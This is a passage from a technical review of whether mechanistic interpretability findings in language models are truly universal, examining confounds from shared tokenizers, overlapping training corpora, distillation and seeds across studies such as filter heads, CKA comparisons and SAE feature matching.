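Newer models often start from a later OpenAI vocabulary. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared ten tokenizers and found that those of GPT-3.5/4, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 form a cluster, because OLMo 2 and Llama 3 both built on the GPT-3.5/4 vocabulary. Vocabularies can therefore differ substantially between versions of the same model family. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) reports that 24,184 of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens also appear in Mistral's vocabulary, but only 9,651 appear in Llama 3's. Qwen's vocabulary also changed. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) matched 131,612 tokens between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, which is 87% of the older vocabulary and 53% of the newer one.

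These figures depend on the counting method. Tokenizers mark the space before a word with different symbols, so a direct comparison can treat the same word as two different tokens. This probably lowers the figure for Llama 2 and Llama 3. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) removed such marks before comparing and found that most tokenizer families had more than 60% in common.

### Glitch tokens

A model that reuses an existing vocabulary can inherit tokens from text it was never trained on. GPT-2's vocabulary includes " SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user, because the name was frequent in the text that OpenAI used for the tokenizer. If a developer reuses this vocabulary but trains on text where the name hardly occurs, the model doesn't learn what the token means. Users noticed that such "glitch tokens" produce garbled or unrelated output.

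Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched for them systematically. In each model they picked out the 2% of tokens whose vectors looked least trained. They then gave the model repetitive prompts that would normally make it very likely to produce the token, and confirmed a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%. Their counts are low when tokenizer and model come from the same text, and higher when they don't:

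| Model | Tokenizer fitted to | Model trained on | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | WebText | WebText | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-J | WebText | the Pile | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | the Pile | the Pile | 10 of 993 |
| Pythia | the Pile | the Pile | 14 of 993 |
| OLMo 1.7 | the Pile | Dolma | 178 of 993 |

GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 both reuse GPT-2's tokenizer, so they inherited the token " SolidGoldMagikarp". It failed the test in both models but not in GPT-2, because they were trained on different data from GPT-2.

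The under-trained tokens in GPT-NeoX-20B include "FFIRMED", " affidav" and " taxp", which look like pieces of "AFFIRMED", "affidavit" and "taxpayer". Byte-pair encoding keeps the intermediate pieces of a word after assembling the whole, and court opinions in the Pile are a likely source of these. "FFIRMED" is also an under-trained token in OLMo 1.7, a model trained on a different corpus, Dolma. Similarly, Qwen1.5, StableLM 2 and Llama 3 all have the under-trained token " ForCanBeConverted". Llama 3 adopted OpenAI's later vocabulary, so the other two probably drew on that vocabulary as well.

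GPT-J and Phi-2 both use GPT-2's list of tokens, which includes " SolidGoldMagikarp". If a researcher found that this string puts both models into a similar internal state, the finding would look like a replication, because Land and Bartolo describe the models as independent. But the similarity on this string would arise only because the models share a token list. Part of the phenomenon should appear in any model with unused tokens, whatever the tokens are, because every training step lowers the scores of tokens that are not the right answer. Tokens that are never the right answer all receive much the same push, so their output vectors end up pointing in a similar direction.

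### Web corpora under different names

Most newer models are not trained on the Pile, but newer corpora can still share sources with older ones. RedPajama, which the company Together released with several partners in 2023, imitates the mixture that Meta reported for the first Llama. *Training Data for Large Language Model* (2024) lists its seven sources: Common Crawl, C4, GitHub, arXiv, books, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. The Pile draws on all of these except C4, which is an extract from Common Crawl. About 87% of RedPajama comes from Common Crawl. FineWeb-Edu, on which Fu and colleagues trained their models of numbers, also comes from Common Crawl.

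Developers apply similar quality tests and so tend to keep similar pages, which makes their corpora even more alike. Defects in Common Crawl can also reach several corpora at once. In Common Crawl text, Gao and colleagues found about 180,000 copies of a line from standard forum software, "select the forum that you want to visit from the selection below".

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that about half of the distinct documents in OpenWebText, an open imitation of WebText, are also in the Pile, and about half of those in RedPajama come from C4. Counting identical documents probably underestimates the overlap, because two projects that extract the same page with different software get slightly different text. EleutherAI, for instance, used one program for Pile-CC and another for OpenWebText2. The figures also predate Dolma and FineWeb-Edu.

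The same work searched training corpora for questions from well-known language tests. The Winograd Schema Challenge asks which noun a pronoun refers to, and the search found 29% of its questions in C4, 30% in OSCAR (another Common Crawl extract), 32% in the Pile and 58% in RedPajama. *Dolma* (2024), which documents a corpus of three trillion tokens, reports that for several datasets, more than 90% of the test questions appear in the corpus. Interpretability researchers who build prompts from such tests may be giving every model text that was in its training data.

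Corpora still differ outside their common core. Gao and colleagues trained three models of identical design on 40 GB samples of the Pile, of raw Common Crawl and of CC-100, a filtered Common Crawl corpus. They measured how many bits each model needed per byte of new text, where fewer bits mean better prediction:

| Text to predict | Trained on the Pile | Trained on raw Common Crawl | Trained on CC-100 |
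|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Pile-CC) | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Code (GitHub) | 0.56 | 0.93 | 1.65 |
| Mathematics problems | 1.52 | 2.62 | 3.18 |

The three models predicted web pages almost equally well, so switching between these corpora is a weak test of a mechanism for ordinary web prose but a much stronger test of one for code or arithmetic.

### Models that learn from other models

GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia started from random weights, but many newer models started from an older model's weights, or trained on text that an older model wrote or helped select. Stanford researchers made Alpaca, released in 2023, by fine-tuning Llama on answers from an OpenAI model. Microsoft trained Phi-1 partly on textbooks and exercises that GPT-3.5 had written. To build the FineWeb-Edu dataset, Hugging Face had Llama 3 rate web pages for educational value, trained a classifier on the ratings, and kept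 the pages that the classifier scored highly. Even the Pile depends slightly on an older model, because EleutherAI used GPT-3 to generate search terms for collecting YouTube subtitles.

Distillation links models more closely, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Google distilled the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 from a larger model. Karkada and colleagues found the circle of months in this version, so some of the model's geometry may come from imitating the teacher rather than directly from word counts.

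A difference in tokenizers no longer prevents distillation. *Beyond Token Alignment* studies distillation between models with different vocabularies. Tokens in both vocabularies transfer directly, and the method handles the rest separately. In the paper's tests, the shared tokens made up between 53% and 94% of the teacher's vocabulary. One model can therefore be distilled from another even if the two differ in tokenizer, architecture and original corpus.

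A copy of a model's weights contains all of its circuits. A new model trained on text that another model wrote picks up that model's phrasing and mistakes, but it must form its own circuits for producing them.

### The models side by side

The table below gives the origins of the models compared most often. "Not checked" marks a detail that the table leaves open but that the developer may have disclosed. "Transformer" alone means that the table omits finer design details.

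| Model | Corpus | Tokenizer | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | WebText | new, fitted to WebText | transformer, learned positions |
| GPT-J | the Pile | GPT-2's | transformer, rotary positions, parallel blocks |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | the Pile | new, fitted to the Pile | almost identical to GPT-J |
| Pythia | the Pile, with and without near-duplicates | GPT-NeoX-20B's | transformer, rotary positions, parallel blocks |
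| Mamba (130M) | the Pile | GPT-NeoX-20B's | state-space model, no attention |
| RWKV-4 | not checked | not checked | recurrent network |
| OPT | partly the Pile | not checked | transformer, sequential blocks |
| OLMo 1.7 | Dolma | GPT-NeoX-20B's | transformer |
| OLMo 2 | not checked | built on GPT-3.5/4's | transformer |
| Llama 1 | Common Crawl, C4, GitHub, arXiv, books, Wikipedia, Stack Exchange | not checked | transformer, rotary positions |
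| Llama 2 | not checked | 32,000 tokens, three-quarters of them also in Mistral's | transformer, rotary positions |
| Llama 3 | not checked | built on GPT-3.5/4's | transformer, rotary positions, gated feed-forward network |
| Gemma | not checked | 256,000 tokens, origin not checked | transformer |
| Qwen1.5 | not checked | about 152,000 tokens, probably built on GPT-3.5/4's | transformer |

### Two replications recounted

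Kantamneni and Tegmark report that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers in the same way. Each model represents a number on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and adds two numbers by combining their helices, much as one adds hours on a clock face. Interventions on the activations supported the helical representation in all three models.

The three models were trained on only two corpora, because GPT-J and Pythia both learned from the Pile. How far Meta's later collection overlaps with the Pile is unknown. The models also come from two design lineages, both of them transformers with rotary position embeddings. Their tokenizers differ nominally, with a single token for each whole number up to 361 in GPT-J, 557 in Pythia and 999 in Llama 3.1. But Kantamneni and Tegmark used only problems with numbers from 0 to 99, so that every answer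 would be one token in all three models. This sensibly simplifies the analysis, but it also means that the three tokenizers treat the task identically. The evidence for the helix therefore comes from roughly two partly independent cases, with almost no variation in how numbers are tokenized. The evidence for the roles of particular heads and neurons comes from a single case, because Kantamneni and Tegmark traced those in detail only in GPT-J.

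In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found that models' predictions during training first follow the frequency of single words, and then the frequencies of longer and longer sequences. This finding concerns behaviour, not internal mechanisms, but the inference has the same form as in claims about shared mechanisms. The analysis covers 1,418 model instances, counting each saved checkpoint of a training run separately, but every run used one of only two datasets, the Pile or OpenWebText.

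| Study | Models | Corpora | Tokenizers | Designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | 3 | 2 | 3, identical on the numbers tested | 2 lineages of transformer |
| Michaelov and colleagues | 1,418 instances | 2, with large overlap | at least 2, identical on the words tested | transformer, Mamba and RWKV-4 |

The study's evidence on architecture is strong, because Michaelov and colleagues trained Pythia's design, Mamba and RWKV-4 from six seeds each on the same text in the same order. The phases also appeared when Pythia's design was trained on OpenWebText and on the Pile. But the title's claim about training data is based on comparing these two corpora, which are both mostly English, and about half of OpenWebText's documents are also in the Pile.

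## Comparisons of released models from different families

The cheapest way to test whether a mechanism is universal is to look for it in models that developers have already released. Researchers don't have to train anything, and they can study networks far larger than most universities could afford to build. But they can't control each model's corpus, tokenizer or design, so a comparison can show whether two models share a mechanism, though seldom why.

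### Filter heads in Llama and Gemma

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied how a model picks an item from a list. A typical prompt lists several objects and then asks for the fruit. In the 80-layer Llama-70B, they found attention heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the items that meet the condition. They named these filter heads, after the programming function that returns the items in a list that meet a condition.

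Sen Sharma and colleagues proposed that the query vectors of filter heads hold the condition ("is this a fruit?") and that the key vectors hold the meanings of the items. They tested this by moving queries between prompts:

1. Run the model on a prompt that asks for the fruit in a list, and save the queries at the end of the prompt.
2. Take a second prompt, with a different list, that asks for the vehicle.
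3. Run the second prompt with the saved queries in place of its own. If the queries carry the condition, the model should now choose the fruit in the second list.

A search over all the model's heads selected 79, fewer than 2% of the total. Moving the queries of these filter heads made the model choose the fruit in 86% of test cases, while moving the queries of 79 random heads never did. Switching off the filter heads cut accuracy from 100% to 22.5%, while switching off random heads left it at 99.6%. The filter heads also selected people by profession (84%), but they worked less well for nationality (50%) and hardly at all for rhymes (4%).

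This is thorough evidence about Llama-70B. Sen Sharma and colleagues also report results for Google's Gemma-27B, and suggest that some computational patterns arise from task demands rather than architectural constraints. A second family supports that suggestion only if it acquired the mechanism independently. Meta and Google certainly assembled different datasets, but Shang and colleagues list Llama and Gemma among the models trained on overlapping collections of Common Crawl, GitHub, books and Wikipedia. Neither company has released its training text, so outsiders cannot measure the overlap. Web pages and code both contain many lists, so a model trained on either is trained on many examples of picking items out of them.

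The two models also share the transformer design, and one of the study's results suggests that this matters. When the question comes before the list, moving the queries has almost no effect. The model marks each item as a match or not while reading it, and later retrieves the marked item. A transformer language model processes each item using only the text up to that point, so it can mark items this way only if the question came first. The same model therefore solves the same task by two mechanisms, and which one it uses depends partly on the direction in which its design lets information flow. Task demands may well explain why both mechanisms check every item against a condition, but they don't explain why the model uses filter heads to do it.

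### Four tasks in three small models

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found much less agreement among Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its feed-forward networks has 64 parts, only eight of which process any given token. Xu tested the models on four tasks: completing a range of years with a later year, continuing sequences such as the days of the week, recalling which of two people lives in which city, and indirect object identification. The last task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary".

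Earlier research on GPT-2 had identified several kinds of attention head that contribute to this last task. Xu looked for four of them. Previous-token heads and induction heads are the two parts of the induction circuit. Name-mover heads look from the end of the sentence to the name that should come next (Mary), and S-inhibition heads look to the repeated name (John) and make it less likely. For each kind, Xu picked the heads that showed the pattern most clearly, replaced their outputs with an average over all prompts, and measured how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost or gained:

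| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Xu concludes that each model relies mainly on a different kind of head. Across all four tasks, no two of the twelve task-model combinations had the same main kind of head with effects of similar size. The size condition is important because previous-token heads mattered most in OLMoE on three tasks and in Pythia on the fourth.

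The table also shows a similarity between Pythia and OLMo that is not visible in the ranking. Removing the S-inhibition heads lowered Pythia's score by 33 points and OLMo's by 32, while removing random heads from the same layers lowered them by about 4 and 7 on average. By this test the two models share a component, and the main difference is that Pythia also depends on its previous-token heads. Even in OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads cut the right name's lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95 logits, although the right name stayed ahead on nearly every prompt. The three models may differ more in how much the answer depends on each component than in which components they have.

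Xu lists three tokenizers, but the first OLMo models took theirs from GPT-NeoX-20B, as Pythia did. The prompts also contain only words that are single tokens in all three models, so tokenization hardly varies. Xu lists the Pile as the training data for Pythia and DCLM, a filtered web corpus, as the training data for the other two, though OLMo's data is described in one place only as "DCLM-aligned". The comparison includes one trained instance of each model.

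Results were more uniform for induction, a simpler mechanism. In a companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), Xu applied much the same procedure to seven models with between 51 million and 7 billion parameters, trained on four corpora, and found that a group of three to six heads was necessary for induction in every model. Most claims of universality rest on a narrower range of corpora, but two details weaken this evidence. In the test, a model must complete a repeated pair of random tokens, and the three larger models did so only 1% to 5% of the time with all their heads intact. This is far above chance, but it means the heads are necessary for something these models seldom do on this test. The smallest model was trained on simple children's stories, to which Xu added a retrieval exercise that also replaced the random-token test, so its corpus was designed to require a retrieval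 mechanism.

Models agree more on induction than on the four larger tasks, which is unsurprising because copying a repeated sequence takes two steps and a transformer has few obvious ways to arrange them. Indirect object identification combines several such operations, and networks can differ in how much they rely on each one and still produce the right name.

### Why disagreement is informative

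A shared corpus, tokenizer and design all make agreement between models more likely. If two models share all three and still differ, the shared factors cannot explain the difference, so they don't weaken this evidence as they would weaken evidence of agreement. In the earlier worked example, the universal hypothesis and the corpus hypothesis both predicted that models trained on the same corpus would agree, so a genuine disagreement between two such models would refute both.

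Among Xu's models, OLMo and OLMoE come closest to a pair trained on the same text. If they did learn from the same text, that text does not determine which heads a model relies on to identify an indirect object. The difference between their heads must then come from the mixture-of-experts design, the seed or some detail of training. The difference between Pythia and OLMo is harder to explain because the two models differ in both corpus and design.

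However, the disagreement has to be real, and imperfect methods can easily produce a false one. If a search misses an existing mechanism 20% of the time, two models that both have the mechanism will appear to disagree in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of comparisons. Xu's random controls give some idea of the noise. In the S-inhibition test in OLMo, the first random draw of heads raised accuracy by 5 points, which made the effect of the chosen heads look infinitely larger than chance. Over ten draws, random heads lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average, and the effect of the chosen heads was about 5 times as large. On sequences such as the days of the week, the chosen heads lowered OLMo's score by 81 points, but random heads from the same layer lowered it by 57.

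A difference between models also can't be attributed to their families unless models differ more between families than within them. Xu's comparison of three models cannot establish this, because two training runs of Pythia 1B might rely on different kinds of head too.

### Why likeness within a family has no single explanation

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (2026) compares the circuits that transformers with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters use to decide which of two numbers is larger, both within and between model families. Models in Alibaba's Qwen family had very similar circuits, in which a few attention heads in a particular place write the relevant signal. In models from other families, the information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. All the models can compare numbers, so the study concludes that similar behaviour doesn't imply a shared mechanism.

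That conclusion is sound, but the similarity among Qwen models is hard to interpret. The tokenizer is one plausible cause. Qwen splits numbers into single digits, so to compare 417 with 382, a model has to use attention heads to find the leading digits and bring them together. A model that gives each of these numbers its own token, as Llama 3 does, can learn the number's size as part of the token's vector, which would make it available from the first layer. This would explain the earlier signal in other families if their tokenizers work like Llama 3's. But Qwen models also share much of their training text and design, and distillation from a larger Qwen model could add to the similarity.

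Suppose that sharing a corpus adds *a* to the similarity of two models, sharing a tokenizer adds *b*, and sharing a design adds *c*. Models in the same family share all three, and models in different families may share none. Comparing the two groups then estimates only the sum *a* + *b* + *c*. If the sum is 0.6, the corpus could contribute all of it, or each factor could contribute 0.2. Adding more models of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't show how much each factor contributes.

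Pairs of models that share some factors but not others can help separate the effects of those factors. In the earlier table of origins, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B differ mainly in tokenizer, and Pythia and the small Mamba model differ mainly in design. Such pairs were not built as controlled comparisons and usually differ in some other way too (GPT-NeoX-20B is more than three times the size of GPT-J), but they are more useful than another model from a family already in the sample.

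Differences in memorization also complicate comparisons between model families. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, examined 20 models from six families whose training text is public: Pythia, three generations of OLMo, OpenLLaMA and StarCoder, which was trained on code. They gave each model 32 tokens from its own training corpus and counted the passage as memorized if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. In every family, larger models memorized more. Rates differed between families by up to a factor of 100. StarCoder had the highest rate, at nearly 10%, and OLMo 1 had the lowest.

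To find the heads responsible, Chen and colleagues replaced each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and measured how much the recited text changed. The distribution of important heads across layers was consistent within each family but differed between families. They attribute this pattern to each family's training recipe, which includes its corpus, design and training procedure, so it remains unclear which of these shared factors is responsible.

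The test itself adds another confound. A model can recite only text that it has seen, so researchers have to test each family on passages from its own corpus. StarCoder's test passages are all code, while Pythia's are extracts from the Pile. If reciting code and reciting prose depend on different heads, the families will look different even if their networks are organised in the same way. Chen and colleagues found that code and other highly structured text made up 75% of what Pythia 1B memorized but only 45% of what the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 memorized, although part of that gap comes from how they classified a mixed portion of OLMo 2's corpus. One remedy would be to compare Pythia and StarCoder on code files that occur in both their corpora.

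A trait shared by all three generations of OLMo could also have several explanations. The Allen Institute changed the corpus each time and the tokenizer between the first generation and the second, so such a trait would have persisted through more changes than one shared by all sizes of Pythia. But the same institute built all three generations, and their corpora probably share many sources.

### Comparing whole representations

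Other researchers skip the search for particular mechanisms and measure how similar two models' representations are overall. The usual measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Its calculation takes three steps:

1. Run both models on the same n inputs and record the activations at some layer. Subtract the average from each model's activations, which leaves two matrices, X and Y, with one row per input.
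2. Multiply every row of X by every other row. The result, K = XXᵀ, is an n × n table of how alike the first model's representations of any two inputs are. Do the same for the second model to get L = YYᵀ.
3. Compare the two tables entry by entry:

CKA = Σ K<sub>ij</sub>L<sub>ij</sub> / √(Σ K<sub>ij</sub>² × Σ L<sub>ij</sub>²).

The score is 1 if the tables are proportional to each other. It depends only on relations among inputs, so the models can have different numbers of dimensions, and rotating either model's activations does not change the score.

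The CKA averages from Usama and Chang given earlier (0.612 for trained pairs, 0.864 for untrained ones) come from 14 models and 800 reasoning problems. Untrained pairs also scored higher on a second measure, the proportion of an input's five nearest neighbours that two models share (0.592, compared with 0.435 for trained pairs).

An untrained network can score highly because it still responds to its input. Random weights tend to preserve rough similarities between inputs, so two problems that share many words will probably have similar representations in any random network. The agreement between networks therefore comes partly from the test problems.

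Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) also show, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that CKA is high even for unrelated data when the representations have many dimensions and the inputs are few. For two independent sets of random activations with n inputs and d dimensions each, the expected score is roughly d/(n + d), which is 0.84 for 800 inputs and 4,096 dimensions. The effect is smaller for real activations because they are concentrated in fewer directions. It can't explain the neighbour scores, since chance agreement on five neighbours out of 800 is below 1%, but it may have inflated the untrained CKA figure more than the trained one.

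The baseline changes how other scores should be interpreted, whatever its cause. Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where the activations begin to indicate whether the answer will be right. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They infer that findings about early processing, including induction heads, should carry over from one architecture to another. But 0.875 is barely above the score for untrained networks, which contain no induction heads, so it can't support that inference.

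They also found a CKA of 0.000 at the embedding layer, where each token has only its own fixed vector, and they take this to mean that overlapping tokenizers do not cause the similarity in later layers. The zero may have a simpler explanation. They measured activations at the last token of each prompt, and prompts for chat models usually end with the same few formatting tokens. If the last token is the same in every prompt, its embedding is too, and subtracting the average leaves only zeros. The score would then be zero however much the tokenizers overlapped.

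### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and its critics

The most ambitious claim based on such measures is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that capable models approach a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues tested it on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they used a vision model to find the ten nearest images and a language model to find the ten captions nearest to the image's own caption. They then counted how many image-caption pairs appeared in both sets. The overlap was larger for more capable language models. This design has an advantage over comparisons among language models, because a network trained only on images shares no training text or tokenizer with a language model.

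Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 204 pairs of vision and language models and corrected for chance similarity. They shuffled one model's inputs many times, so that images no longer matched captions, and recalculated the similarity each time. They then counted only similarity above the level found with shuffled inputs. Huh and colleagues had reported the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours deep models because they have more pairs to choose from, so the correction also uses the best match in the shuffled data.

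After the correction, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models' representations converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the overall arrangement of inputs.

Shuffling removes only the similarity that two models would show on unrelated inputs. If two language models process a sentence similarly because they learned from the same web pages, that similarity disappears when the sentences no longer match, so the correction leaves it in as genuine similarity. The Aristotelian hypothesis is better supported than the original, but the correction does not control for shared training data.

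Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that in a set of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbours of a car may be the few other vehicles. They compared nearest neighbours in a vision model and a language model as they enlarged the set. With 1,024 items, 13.5% of the ten nearest neighbours matched, but with 15 million, 0.8% did, which is still far above chance. Agreement between models trained on the same kind of data remained stable as the set grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models represent broad categories similarly but differ in how they arrange the details.

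Shared training data would produce this contrast, since two language models have been trained on many of the same pages and a vision model on none of them. But models that receive different information should also differ on details, even if they learned from the same world. A photograph of a car shows its angle and lighting, while the caption may give the make and the year. The contrast therefore doesn't establish that shared training data is responsible.

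Shang and colleagues defend a version of the Platonic hypothesis based on their measure of the directions between inputs. They acknowledge that today's large models can't have completely independent training data. By "independently trained" they mean models with different designs, objectives and data curation, which may still share some data sources. They give three reasons to think that shared data isn't the whole explanation.

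Untrained networks score near zero, which shows that neither the measure nor the architecture alone creates the similarity. But this baseline cannot distinguish the influence of the training corpus from that of the world it describes, because both begin with training.

Another reason is that models are still similar when their training differed greatly. A large vision model trained on captioned web images and a smaller one trained on ImageNet scored 0.38, compared with an average of 0.45 for vision models. Llama 3 8B and Bloomz-560M, a much smaller multilingual model, scored 0.61, compared with an average of 0.73 for language models. These pairs show that models can be similar without being equally capable. They are a weaker test of shared data, because the models in each pair differ in both size and data, and both scores are below average, as they would be if data mattered. Shang and colleagues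 also report that the choice of dataset made little difference among vision models with the same training objective. This evidence is more direct, but they offer no equivalent for text.

The comparison between vision and language models is the strongest of the three. Training on captions could have given some of the vision models information about text, but it doesn't seem to have affected the result much, since DINO, which learns from images without captions, was about as similar to Llama (0.306) as the caption-trained CLIP was (0.311). Overlapping text cannot explain DINO's similarity. The images and text may still be related because people chose both what to photograph and what to write about, but that dependence is much weaker than the dependence created by training on the same pages.

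Similarity is also much lower across modalities than within language. For steps between concepts, it averaged 0.91 for pairs of language models and 0.49 for pairs of a vision model and a language model. Something other than common text must account for the agreement between vision and language models. The additional agreement among language models could come from their common text, their similar designs or the fact that they all process language. Shang and colleagues leave open how much the text contributes, which researchers could find out only by comparing language models trained on separate corpora.

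## Experiments with the same corpus and tokenizer but different seeds or architectures

Researchers can remove part of the confounding found in released models by keeping the corpus and tokenizer fixed and changing only the seed or the architecture. If a mechanism disappears under a new seed, it depended partly on the initial weights or the order of the data. If it disappears in a network without attention heads, it depended on them. If it survives both changes, the cause may be anything that stayed the same, including the prediction task, the corpus and the tokenizer. These experiments can therefore refute a claim that a mechanism is universal, but they can't show that it would survive a change of corpus or tokenizer.

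### Neurons and attention heads in different seeds

The simplest comparison pairs single neurons. A researcher runs two models on the same text, records how strongly every neuron responds to every token, and looks for pairs that respond to the same tokens. Gurnee and colleagues did this in 2024 with GPT-2 models that differed only in seed. According to Wang and colleagues, the study found that only 1–5% of neurons were universal. The networks could still have much in common, because a new seed can mix the same features differently within single neurons.

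Attention heads are more regular. Trott looked for previous-token heads in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes. He scored each head on a sentence of n tokens by

R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1),

where A(i, i − 1) is the share of its attention that the head directs from token i to the token just before it, and the sum runs from i = 2 to n. A head that always attends to the preceding token scores 1. Trott used sentences from ten English stories and followed the highest-scoring head in each model through training. In all four sizes the score rose sharply at around step 1,000, when the model had processed about 2 billion of its 300 billion tokens. The curves of two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, and those of models of different sizes had an average of 0.95. Larger models started slightly earlier and reached higher scores.

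The location of these heads varied more. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest ones formed in layer 3 under some seeds and layer 4 under others. Across model sizes, they tended only loosely towards the middle layers.

The timing is probably less uniform than a correlation of 0.99 suggests. Most of Trott's checkpoints come from the first 1,000 steps, so each curve is a long flat stretch followed by a rise. Any two curves of that shape will correlate strongly. He also measured only where the heads attend and acknowledges that he did not test what they contribute to predictions.

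The bigger limitation is that the models with different seeds were all trained on the Pile with the same schedule, so the onset at 2 billion tokens could be a property of transformers, of this corpus or of the schedule. Trott notes that other researchers have seen several kinds of specialised circuit begin to form at between 2 and 10 billion tokens. That range is wide enough that the corpus could have a substantial effect on the timing.

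A more complicated ability improves at about the same time. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, tested how Pythia models separate the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They compared the distance between a model's two representations of the word with people's ratings of how related the meanings were. Agreement with the ratings improved markedly at steps 1,000 and 2,000. In the smallest model, attention from the noun to the adjective rose over the same period in two heads of layer 3. Disabling the heads they had identified impaired performance. They reproduced the developmental analysis in all the seeds of this model.

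However, the adjective always came directly before the noun in these sentences, so a previous-token head could supply the clue without being specialised for meaning. When Rivière and Trott moved the clue or replaced the adjective with a verb, the heads of the smallest model were only partly robust. The improvement in disambiguation may therefore result from the heads that Trott measured, in which case it isn't a separate example of regularity across seeds.

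### The same features in different coordinates

SAEs allow a finer comparison than neurons or heads, but comparing them across seeds is difficult because two models may both represent "animal" and use different directions for it. The layers of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers to which each layer adds its results. In Pythia-70m, this list has 512 numbers for each token. Ignoring the normalisation steps, we could rotate this 512-dimensional space, adjust every component that reads from it or writes to it, and get exactly the same predictions. Little in the training objective therefore ties "animal" to one particular direction.

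McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a preprint, examined this in nine seeds of Pythia-70m:

1. Train an SAE on the activations of one seed.
2. Use it to reconstruct the activations of another seed. The result is the explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. Its mean was between −2.11 and 0.75, depending on the layer, and it was negative from the middle of the network onwards.
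3. Find the rotation R that brings the second seed's activations A₂ as close as possible to the first seed's activations A₁, by minimising ‖A₂R − A₁‖.
4. Apply the original SAE to the rotated activations. The explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

McCann also found that R was statistically indistinguishable from a random rotation. The distance between R and the identity matrix I is

‖R − I‖ = √(2d − 2 tr R),

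where d is the number of dimensions and tr R is the sum of the diagonal entries of R. A random rotation has a trace near zero, so for d = 512 the distance should be about √1024 = 32. The average was 31.99. McCann concludes that the seeds learn the same features, up to a rotation.

The reconstruction scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem. In a small transformer that McCann trained on sequences of brackets, an SAE explained 94–98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. An SAE can evidently reconstruct almost any data with the right mean and covariance, so a rotation that aligns the covariance of two seeds' activations could restore the score even if the individual features differed.

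A more informative test is whether each feature fires on the same tokens in both seeds. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation between a feature's activations in the two seeds was at most 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. The proportion of features with a correlation above 0.5 ranged from 15% in the worst layer to 51% in the best. The rotation recovers something the seeds share, but many features still fire differently.

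McCann also trained a separate SAE on each seed. Before any rotation, at least 99% of the features in the intermediate layers had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average similarity was above 0.9. This is hard to explain if the seeds differ by a random rotation, because the closest of 4,096 random directions (the number of features in each dictionary) in 512 dimensions typically has a similarity below 0.2. One possible explanation is that the SAEs all started from the same initial weights and many of their directions hardly moved during training, in which case the match would not be evidence about the language models. McCann attributes the mismatch between directions and reconstruction to the half of the SAE that detects features, and he is right that similar directions alone aren't enough to show universality.

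### How much SAEs vary on one model

A shared seed has probably misled researchers before. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2026) that every SAE in its public collection for Gemma 2 began from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think this helps explain why another group matched features so successfully between layers of those models.

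Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same model, with the same text in the same order, changing only the SAE's seed. An SAE's encoder detects each feature, and its decoder holds the direction used to rebuild the activations. They paired the features of the two SAEs one-to-one, once by encoder and once by decoder, making the average similarity as high as possible each time. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

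Two SAEs trained on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features. For Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 features each shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Some of the unmatched features had clear interpretations, such as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, so each training run evidently misses some real features.

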